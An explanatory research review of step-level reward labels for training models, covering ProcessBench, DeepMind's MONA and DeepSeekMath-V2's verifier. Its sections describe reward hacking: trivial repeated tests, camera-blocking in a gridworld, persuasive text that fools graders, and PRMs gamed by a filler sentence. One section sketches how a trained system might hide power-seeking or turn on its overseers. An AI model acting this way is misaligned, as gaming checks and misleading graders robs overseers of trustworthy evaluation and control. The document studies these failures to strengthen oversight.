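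The filter probably helps with these cases by removing many of them. When a flawed step leads to a right answer, rollout labeling will usually mark the step as correct. If the judge marks it as wrong, the filter drops the solution. This keeps the PRM from learning that the step was sound, though it also learns nothing else from that solution. The method still needs an answer key, and when both sources make the same mistake, the bad label stays in the data.

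### What else could explain the human labels' lead

PRM800K and the Qwen data differed in more than the source of their labels. PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, was less than a third of the size, which should have put it at a disadvantage. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while those in both tests came from open models, most of them from the Qwen family. This mismatch should have favoured the automatic labels and may account for some of their small lead in best-of-8.

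Other differences favoured the human labels. OpenAI had chosen solutions that fooled its reward model, so the dataset contains many errors that are hard to spot. Its labellers also stopped at the first mistake, which is what models must find on ProcessBench. Nobody has hand-labelled the 860,000 Qwen solutions, so it isn't clear how much of the ten-point lead over judge labels comes from human labelling.

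Jia and colleagues removed some of these differences by training several PRMs on the same Math-Shepherd solutions, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The PRM trained with the rollout labels scored 27.8 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained without those labels, using only whether each final answer was right, scored 40.2. To keep this second PRM from relying only on the end of a solution, they predicted the chance that the solution was wrong from a weighted average of the error probabilities at every step. A step with error probability *p* had a weight proportional to *e*^(*p*/α), so steps with higher error probabilities counted for more, but every step had some weight.

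So a method that used less information than Math-Shepherd was better at finding errors, because it assumed that a wrong answer must come from at least one wrong step. However, the method wrongly treats flawed reasoning as entirely sound when the final answer is right. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their PRMs still perform worse than those trained on human step labels.

Ding and colleagues make the best case for rollout labels. They used rollouts only on problems that the completer usually solves, adjusted each label for the completer's success rate on the whole problem, and softened the labels of steps just before the apparent error. These changes raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for PRM800K, without human labels or a stronger judge. Much of the weakness in the Qwen team's rollout labels therefore came from how the team produced and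 used them.

But the method's treatment of right answers limits its value for oversight. It accepts every step of a solution with a right answer if the completer usually solves the problem, because checking each step would take too much computation. That is reasonable on easy problems, where few such solutions are flawed, but the training data would still contain no rejected steps from solutions that ended in the right answer. The method also seems to depend on the data, since Jia and colleagues scored only 29.1 when they applied it to Math-Shepherd's solutions.

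### Finding wrong steps in late 2026

ProcessBench scores have changed less than one might expect. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to act as a critic, scored 87.9 in December 2024. That is still the highest score in a November 2026 comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out the current frontier models. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter PRM scores 75.8, a little below the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM from 2025.

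The GPRM model reads the rest of the solution before it scores a step. In the researchers' analysis, this reduced the share of cases in which the model marked the wrong step as the error from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising detours that later proved useful. But if this score were used as a training reward, it would depend on what the policy wrote after the step, so it would not be independent of the outcome.

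Newer tests use harder problems and solutions from stronger models. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in solutions to recent olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Under their strict rules, a step failed if it relied on a claim that the solution hadn't properly justified. On the task of finding the first error, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 did best with 69.7. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and weak checkers generally failed by accepting almost every step.

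Leniency is still common among stronger models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, chosen partly because an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts on them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced and rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but this fell to 55.1% when it also had to identify the actual errors and explain them properly.

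That drop matters for endorsement because a judge that rejects a proof for the wrong reason may penalise a sound step and miss the faulty one. A developer who checked only the judge's overall verdicts wouldn't notice.

The evidence is thinner outside mathematics. *CatchBench* (2026) gave language models records of failed runs by AI agents and asked which step was the decisive mistake. Even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named the wrong step about half the time.

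## Google DeepMind's MONA: step rewards that may not look at outcomes

The Qwen team measured how well different labels teach a model to find wrong steps. Even with labels that caught every wrong step, a policy could still have a reason to choose a step for the sake of later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method meant to remove that reason. MONA credits each action only with its own reward, but that reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer is not allowed to look at what the action led to, which rules out Math-Shepherd's labels.

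A step in this work is usually larger than a line of reasoning. It can be a turn of dialogue, a web request or a set of software tests, and it ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to.

### Hacks that need more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step* hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief and gets a good rating. In *multi-step* hacking, the agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might write weak tests for a program and then a poor program that passes them. The program would have failed good tests, and the weak tests alone would have earned the agent little reward.

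The MONA paper considers multi-step reward hacking more dangerous than the single-step kind because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations that no overseer has seen before. Its example of an unfamiliar strategy is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. If the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. To avoid such hacks, MONA also gives up such discoveries.

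### What each action is trained to maximise

Let *sᵢ* be the situation at step *i*, *aᵢ* the action and *r* the reward. The two methods train the agent to choose the action that maximises:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + E[γ*r*(*sᵢ*₊₁, *aᵢ*₊₁) + γ²*r*(*sᵢ*₊₂, *aᵢ*₊₂) + …]
- MONA: *r*ᴵ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + *r*ᴬ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

The factor γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. In MONA, *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight in them has to come from the overseer.

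Suppose an agent can write thorough tests, which a grader scores 0.8, or trivial ones, which the grader scores 0.7. Its code will later earn a reward of 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds this later reward to the grader's score, giving totals of 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.7 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, only the grader's score counts when the agent chooses which tests to write, so it learns to write thorough ones.

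Feedback on each step doesn't have this effect if training also credits a step with later rewards. In the comments on a blog post he wrote about the method with Farquhar and Lindner, Rohin Shah separated two choices that the phrase "process supervision" tends to merge: whether the feedback judges the process or the outcome, and whether training passes rewards back to earlier steps.

| | Later rewards also count | Only the step's own reward counts |
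|---|---|---|
| Overseer rates the step without seeing what followed | A step judge in ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
| Reward is measured from what the step leads to | Math-Shepherd's reinforcement learning | Imitating whichever candidate step has the highest rollout value |

MONA drops the sum of later rewards that sped up reward hacking in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. It would not have prevented the "Happy Birthday" answers in those experiments, though, because the reward model gave that step itself too high a score.

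### The theorem on control incentives

The formal argument for MONA uses a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could get more reward by using its action to control that thing. Farquhar and colleagues rely on an earlier result that this incentive exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action.

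In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects later situations and, through them, later rewards. All of those rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control both the situations and the rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. The action still affects later situations, but those situations don't affect any reward that counts. So, by Theorem 3.1, the agent has an incentive to control the immediate situation and the two current rewards, but not later situations or rewards.

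The agent still has an incentive to influence its approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that a bad action will turn out well. The theorem covers only what training rewards, so it can't rule out that a trained model pursues a long-term goal of its own. It also assumes that an action's consequences don't affect its approval, which is false for many automatic step labels.

### Approval may forecast but not observe

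Farquhar and colleagues write that approval "should not depend on direct observations of the consequences of the agent's action". They say this rules out several ways of generating step feedback automatically, and cite three papers as examples. The first is the Math-Shepherd paper by Wang and colleagues. The second is *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024), whose method needs the final answers to its training problems but no step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes this method as deriving "pseudo-process supervision directly from outcome supervision". The third is *GLoRe* (2024), which uses a stepwise outcome reward model to find the first error in a draft solution, so that another model can repair the draft from there. The blog post more bluntly excludes all "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes".

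The rule does allow an overseer to approve a step because it will probably lead to the right answer, provided that the forecast doesn't depend on what actually happens next. Besides human overseers, Farquhar and colleagues allow hand-written rules, reward models trained on human preferences, prediction markets and AI approvers that look for steps with "epistemic or pragmatic virtues". The agent may explain its action before the overseer rates it, although this makes single-step hacking more likely.

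A judge label can therefore qualify, but only if the judge's training and prompt keep observed results out of its ratings. Rollout labels can't qualify, and neither can labels from a human rater who has seen how the step turned out.

### The test-writing experiment

The main language-model experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash and simple Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem. A frozen model rated each test from 0 to 1 for whether its input was valid and its expected output correct, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. In the second step, the agent wrote code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the code reward.

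Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods these same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests with the reward for the later code. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They admit that this may have affected learning in subtle ways.

Both agents made fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps, but their tests had started to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a string, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a lone space.

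By about step 500, the ordinary agent was clearly cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as the input, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent's solution was eight characters shorter than that, which added 0.016 to its reward. Later in training, the ordinary agent usually repeated one test ten times and returned a constant.

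Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents but did worse on good tests kept out of training. The repeated tests were all correct, so a judge checking them one at a time would have had no reason to reject them.

The rating would not have penalised the MONA agent for writing ten copies of one correct test, so MONA gave it no reason to write varied tests. The agent probably kept writing varied tests because the original model did. Removing the incentive to cheat was enough here, but a model that started out writing trivial tests might have kept writing them.

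### The camera experiment

The other detailed experiment is a simulation on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with at most 50 moves per episode. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

DeepMind computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, and sometimes added random noise to imitate a poor overseer. Agents that looked only one move ahead did not hack. As DeepMind lengthened the horizon over which training counted rewards, the agents first solved the task more reliably and then began to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, DeepMind could use a longer horizon before the agents began to do it.

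DeepMind's released data for a neural-network version give the clearest numbers, which Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, recalculated.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with ideal approval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

DeepMind also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. So MONA changed what training rewarded, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

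These figures show how MONA performs with a nearly perfect overseer. The ideal approval came from a policy that already behaved correctly, and developers who had such a policy would have little need to train another.

### When approval comes from a rollout

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In their loan-application task, an agent summarises an application for a later decision that is supposed to ignore one of the applicant's characteristics. After the agent's first step, a frozen model finished the task, and they used the final reward it obtained as the approval for that step. Training was still myopic, because nothing the agent did later affected the credit for its first step.

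The hacking still returned, because the agent learned to slant the wording of its first step so that the frozen model completed the forbidden strategy without explicit instructions. Using a frozen model removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self but left an incentive to coordinate with the frozen model.

Farquhar and colleagues call this the return of multi-step hacking. In an appendix, they call a similar exploit of a frozen decision-maker a single-step hack, which seems the better name because the agent being trained acts only once. The hack is harmful even in a single step, so shortening the optimisation horizon gives little protection if the reward itself depends on later outcomes.

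This approval is a rollout label based on one continuation, which the frozen model generates. Sampling more continuations, as Math-Shepherd does, would not change the incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts whether it will help the agent, without seeing what the agent does next.
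3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The main experiments used the second method. The third already carries a risk, because traders in a prediction market might notice that an action sets up a hack and bid up its approval without telling the overseer why. Rollout labels belong at the fourth level when a separate model completes the solutions, as in Math-Shepherd, and at the fifth when the policy completes its own.

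At the fifth level, a simulator usually offers some protection because it leaves out parts of the real world, and the agent gains nothing by exploiting the missing parts. Rollouts in mathematics lack this protection because continuing a written solution is the whole task, so the simulation is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues say that a perfect simulator gives incentives similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

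### Fixed answer keys and checks an agent can influence

For a rollout label on a mathematics problem, the arrows run from the step to the text so far, then to the completer's continuation, its answer and the reward. By the theorem's criterion, the policy therefore has an incentive to control the continuation and its answer, but not the answer key, because nothing the policy writes can change the key.

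In a mathematics problem, the policy has no camera to block, so it can earn a high label only by making the completer more likely to reach the correct answer, which the developers want. Like any rollout labels, these depend on outcomes and reward some false steps, but training on them doesn't teach the policy to interfere with the check.

The test-writing task is different because the agent writes part of the check. If its first step were labelled by rollouts, a completer might write eight programs, each of which would have to pass the agent's tests. If the tests are thorough, perhaps five programs pass, for a soft label of about 0.63. If the tests are ten copies of one trivial case, all eight probably pass and the label is 1. Sampling more programs would make the estimates more precise, but the trivial tests would still get the higher label because they are easier to pass.

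The same thing can happen wherever the agent can affect the evidence of its own success. An assistant scored on a user's later satisfaction can gain by changing what the user wants. Uesato and colleagues made this tampering argument informally in 2022. An agent that keeps the records used to judge its work can gain by omitting failures. In each case, a rollout label would reward the first step of the manipulation, even if that step looked harmless.

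The safety of rollout labels depends on whether the agent can influence the check. Code graded on hidden tests that the agent can't alter resembles mathematics with a fixed answer key, while a mathematical proof graded by a model that the agent can influence is more like the case of the assistant and its user. Most tests of step labels have used mathematics with fixed keys, so their results can't show how safe rollout labels would be for agents.

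Small simulated worlds give some idea of the risk. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of older safety tests to text and gave them to language models, scoring each model on both the reward it could observe and a hidden reward for the intended behaviour. In a task where supervision is sometimes absent, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. In a tomato-watering task where the agent can corrupt its own observations, it averaged 13.3 and 3.4. In four tasks where the two rewards were identical, it came close to the maximum in two, did fairly well in a third and failed badly in the fourth.

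The prompts did not state the goal, so some of these failures may reflect confusion. In a boat-racing task, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0, still well short of the maximum of about 45. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the observed reward, which widened the gap between observed and hidden reward. Assigning credit to individual actions more precisely did not close that gap. Better credit assignment is the main practical argument for step labels, but when the reward is flawed, it only helps a model learn that reward more efficiently.

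### Byrnes on what the method can achieve

In the discussion under the blog post, Shah confirmed that MONA is the same idea as the process-based supervision that Byrnes analysed in 2023. Byrnes considered two ways a system might come to seek power. In one, it takes a slightly improper action that nobody notices, such as acquiring some influence it shouldn't have. The action helps with the task, so training reinforces it, and the system gradually becomes bolder and better at hiding what it does. Byrnes agrees that process-based supervision prevents this, because training never reinforces an action for its effects in the world.

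In the other, a system behaves well throughout training and then turns on its overseers to pursue a goal it picked up along the way. Byrnes thinks the method does little to prevent this. To predict what an auditor will approve, a system has to think about what the auditor expects to happen, so it may come to care about the future too. He also accepts that the method trains a system to make its proposals look better than they are, though he finds this less alarming than training it to seize resources.

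His larger objection is that training a system this way could reduce its capability so much that it couldn't do anything significant. In one of his examples, a system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from thousands of similar questions that would achieve nothing. The auditor has to pick out the useful proposal because the system is rewarded only for the auditor's approval, not for how well the aeroplane turns out.

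Requests to buy information are particularly hard for the auditor to judge. Suppose the system proposes to spend $225 on a laser-safety standard, saying it is unsure of a rule. It may already know the rule and have learned that such requests win approval. The auditor can judge whether the standard would help a person who was unsure of the rule, but not whether it would help the system.

Byrnes bases this assessment on a particular kind of future AI that learns and plans somewhat as a brain does, and he warns that it may not apply to language models. Shah was more optimistic when another commenter asked about an agent that operates a computer. If the aim was to book a table, an overseer might wrongly approve a click on the restaurant's menu, but could approve going back at the next step. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He also suggested slightly relaxing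 the rule against observing consequences by letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in principle, MONA need not sacrifice much performance. If approval equals the value of each action under a perfect policy, MONA produces a perfect policy. If approval equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because the agent picks the best next action and its value is calculated as if the expert took over from there. But the most direct way to find out how well the expert would do is to let the expert finish the task, which is the fourth method on their list. An overseer who only forecasts that value doesn't look at the outcome, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

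### The method's limits and the later evidence

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's weaknesses. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, some agents wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test, and the penalty on long code made this a poor strategy. Developers also have to make each step small enough to evaluate and too small to do serious damage on its own, which could severely restrict a very capable system.

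MONA doesn't guarantee that agents will avoid multi-step hacks either, since every step of a hack may happen to look good to the overseer. Limiting how far ahead an agent looks isn't a reliable way to control its safety. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. DeepMind also built an auction in which two agents could profit by colluding over several rounds. Neither ordinary training nor MONA led to stable collusion, so the experiment couldn't show a benefit from MONA.

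Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and Shah wrote at the time that there wasn't much serious reward hacking going on. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluation organisation METR for evidence that such behaviour was increasingly common by mid-2025. In one set of tests described in the MIRI report, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack. These figures don't separate single-step from multi-step hacks, so they don't show how much MONA would have helped.

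Heath, an independent researcher, also extended the camera experiment in March 2026 by replacing the ideal approval with learned approval. Two simple classifiers, trained on sampled episodes, predict whether an action is part of intended behaviour or of a hack. The agent's reward is the difference between their predictions.

The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect a lack of skill, as Heath acknowledges. Heath did not test approval from rollouts by either the overseer or the agent, and lists both as future work. The main evidence on how outcome-based approval affects MONA is therefore still DeepMind's experiment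 with the frozen model.

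## DeepSeekMath-V2: a model judge that begins with human graders

MONA rules out rollout labels but allows a judge that rates work without seeing its outcome. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers had helped develop Math-Shepherd, described a mathematics model trained with roughly this kind of judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts grade proofs, trained a model to predict the grades, and then used that model to reward another model for writing proofs. People supplied no new labels in the last two rounds of training. The paper gives little evidence on whether the judge still applied the experts' standard by then, but other studies have tested the conditions under which it could.

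### Why right answers were not enough

By 2025, models rewarded for right answers had nearly perfect scores in contests that check only the final answer. Shao and colleagues give two reasons for not using the same reward for proofs: right answers can come from bad reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer to check.

Shao and colleagues also found that models trained on answers judged proofs poorly, often accepting ones with obvious flaws. A model like that can't improve much by checking its own work. They thought a model could learn to check proofs because people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution. This is close to Ought's hope of supervising tasks for which nobody has the result.

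### From expert scores to automatic ones

The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Experts scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error or serious gap. Citing a published result didn't count unless the proof also proved that result.

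The team then trained a *verifier*, which reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and gives a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while describing faults that weren't there. Experts therefore graded the verifier's written analyses too, and the team trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those grades. It checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the score.

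Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures, so they show that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, but the experts might not grade them as highly.

The meta-verifier also catches only false alarms. If an analysis reports no faults, the meta-verifier is instructed to accept that fault-finding "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. When training used expert scores, the verifier lost reward for missing a fault. Once automatic labels replaced those scores, the main protection against missed faults was having the verifier read each proof many times.

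The *generator* writes a proof and then assesses it by the same rubric. Its reward is:

0.76 × (verifier's score) + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × (quality of the self-assessment)

The table gives the reward when the self-assessment gets the top quality grade.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
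| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Shao and colleagues designed this reward to make the generator report its own errors, and the reward does this when the verifier also detects them. But if the verifier misses a flaw, the generator earns 0.88 for reporting it and 1 for not reporting it.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find and expert grading took longer. The team therefore automated the labels:

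1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis stands.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets 1.
5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

This procedure completely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no figures. This omission is serious because the claim that the judge can replace its human graders depends on those checks.

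The contest results provide some indirect evidence. For the hardest problems, the system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 verification attempts. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs for 24 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and two 2024 contests, and judged 20 of the problems fully solved. The proofs for those 20 had passed all 64 attempts, and the model usually identified real faults in its other proofs. Unanimous acceptance was therefore a good sign that a proof was correct, though 24 problems is a small sample.

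### A grade for the whole proof

The analysis from DeepSeek's verifier covers a proof's key steps and locates any faults, but training uses one score for the whole proof, so the verifier is not quite a step labeller. If the proof fails at a later step, a correct lemma before it loses reward too. OpenAI's single verdicts from its large PRM also applied to whole solutions.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) is a better example of judge labels on individual steps. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times without an answer key, and a majority vote decided each step's label. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with the majority vote on 89% of steps and with a single check on 76%.

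They then trained a PRM on these labels and used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter policy. The PRM wrote an assessment of each step before giving an overall verdict. Only the verdict determined the reward. The policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for checked answers. Adding the share of correct steps to the reward made the policy worse, because it learned to split simple operations into many steps. Assessing each step can therefore improve a judge even if the reward doesn't count steps separately.

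### Conditions for delegated endorsement

When a person accepts a step, the acceptance is itself the endorsement. A judge's acceptance is only a prediction of what a person would accept. For the prediction to stand in for the person during training, four things have to be true:

- The judge applies the standard that informed people would apply.
- It doesn't infer that the reasoning is sound from the answer.
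- It doesn't share the policy's mistakes.
- It stays accurate on text that the policy has learned to write in order to please it.

#### The same standard

Model judges without special training still fall short of expert graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad and had experts grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Agreement between two experts was 0.76 on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best result without them was 0.53. DeepSeek's verifier also grades without a reference solution or marking scheme, though its training on expert scores should help.

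Kong and colleagues applied such training to a 35-billion-parameter verifier, using about 2,000 expert annotations and repaired proofs that served as extra correct examples. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones, compared with 80.0% and 63.2% for GPT-5.5. Part of the gain came from accepting a proof only when the verifier accepted it in all eight readings. In an earlier version, rewarding the verifier's explanations as well as its verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%. This increase supports DeepSeek's decision to check the reported faults.

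A judge can also be too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full benchmark, nearly always because it treated a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error. A policy trained with such a judge would learn to spell out what mathematicians normally leave unsaid.

Experts also grade by different standards. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level graph theory, agreement between two experts was 0.77 for one set of answers and 0.48 for another. A developer who trains a judge on expert grades therefore has to choose which experts to follow.

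A high correlation between a judge's average scores and human averages can make the judge look more reliable than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models with human averages and found correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems. The paper still recommends human checks on individual proofs. In training, each proof receives its own reward, so a grading error on one proof affects the reward for that proof even if the average is accurate.

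#### Looking past the answer

Problems that only ask for a proof largely satisfy this condition, because the conclusion is in the question. Valid and invalid proofs can end with the same line, so the judge can learn little from that line.

Sun and colleagues found that strong models often work out the answer themselves, so withholding the answer key may not be enough when a problem has a final answer.

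Rahman and colleagues argue that giving a judge the right answer makes it accept flawed steps that lead to that answer and reject sound steps in solutions that end with a wrong one. Their results don't isolate this effect. PRMs trained on labels made without the answer scored 63.9 on ProcessBench when each label came from one check and 67.5 when it came from 16. PRMs trained on labels made with the answer scored 66.4. If those labels also came from one check each, as seems likely, seeing the answer helped overall, though less than the extra checks did.

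There is also evidence that a capable judge can detect solutions that reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for such solutions, and its F1 score against expert annotations was 0.90.

#### Errors in common

DeepSeek's design makes it easy for the verifier and the generator to share mistakes. In each round, the generator starts as a copy of the verifier. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that can both write and check proofs. If that model treats a false lemma as true, the generator may use the lemma and the verifier may accept it.

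If a verifier has a 5% chance of detecting a fault on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has only about a 4% chance of missing the fault in all 64 attempts. But repeated attempts don't help with a kind of fault that the verifier never detects.

A judge from another company should help, though perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes when they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors.

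*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (November 2026) reported a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of models judging the same claims. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, both would accept it 8% of the time. According to the paper, errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output, the case that matters for training.

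In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 proofs, and all four mislabelled the same 26. Each model got between a fifth and just over a quarter of the proofs wrong, so if their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on the same proof about once at most. Some of the 26 may have had wrong reference labels, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

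#### Text written to please the judge

A judge can be accurate on existing solutions and still be a bad reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model's errors may average out over the responses used to test it, but training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores much too high.

Even simple flattery can raise a model judge's scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong mathematics solutions, such as a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. All 14 judges tested were susceptible, with average score increases of up to 8%. The models are now old and the increases were mostly small, but nobody had trained a policy to find the most effective wording.

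In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did train policies against step judges, using a PRM's scores as the only reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult US math competition. With one PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy never answered more than about 4% of the problems correctly.

With the Qwen team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a model trained to find mistakes gave it a high score. DeepSeek's rubric blocks this particular exploit by giving 0 to a solution that doesn't address the problem.

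The first policy exploited the PRM in less obvious ways. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had hardly changed the scores from a larger PRM in the same family. A test on ordinary solutions may therefore not show how a judge will score solutions from a policy trained against it.

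These conditions were harsh because the policy was too weak to solve most AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning reward through correct solutions, and the PRMs gave scores without writing out an analysis. But Rahman and colleagues also saw reward hacking with a PRM that did write one. Their policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. They stopped this by requiring a single answer with nothing after it, and the good results described above came from training with that rule.

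A judge can also learn to game a second model that checks its critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), judges rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many critiques. Under another version of the reward, they repeated the same critique.

DeepSeek's main defence is to keep retraining the verifier on the generator's new proofs. This should work well for faults that the verifier finds in some attempts and misses in others. But if the generator produces a kind of bad argument that the verifier never flags, the automatic procedure labels the proof 1, and retraining teaches the verifier to keep accepting such arguments.

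### Critiques that people can check

Researchers in *scalable oversight* study how people can supervise work they can't fully check unaided. They would not expect a judge to replace people altogether. One proposal is to have the judge explain its objections so that a person can check them.

DeepSeek's experts used the verifier's analyses to help them grade proofs, and Shao and colleagues found that checking a reported fault was easier than finding one. A critique that reports no faults helps much less, because the reader has to search the whole proof to check it.

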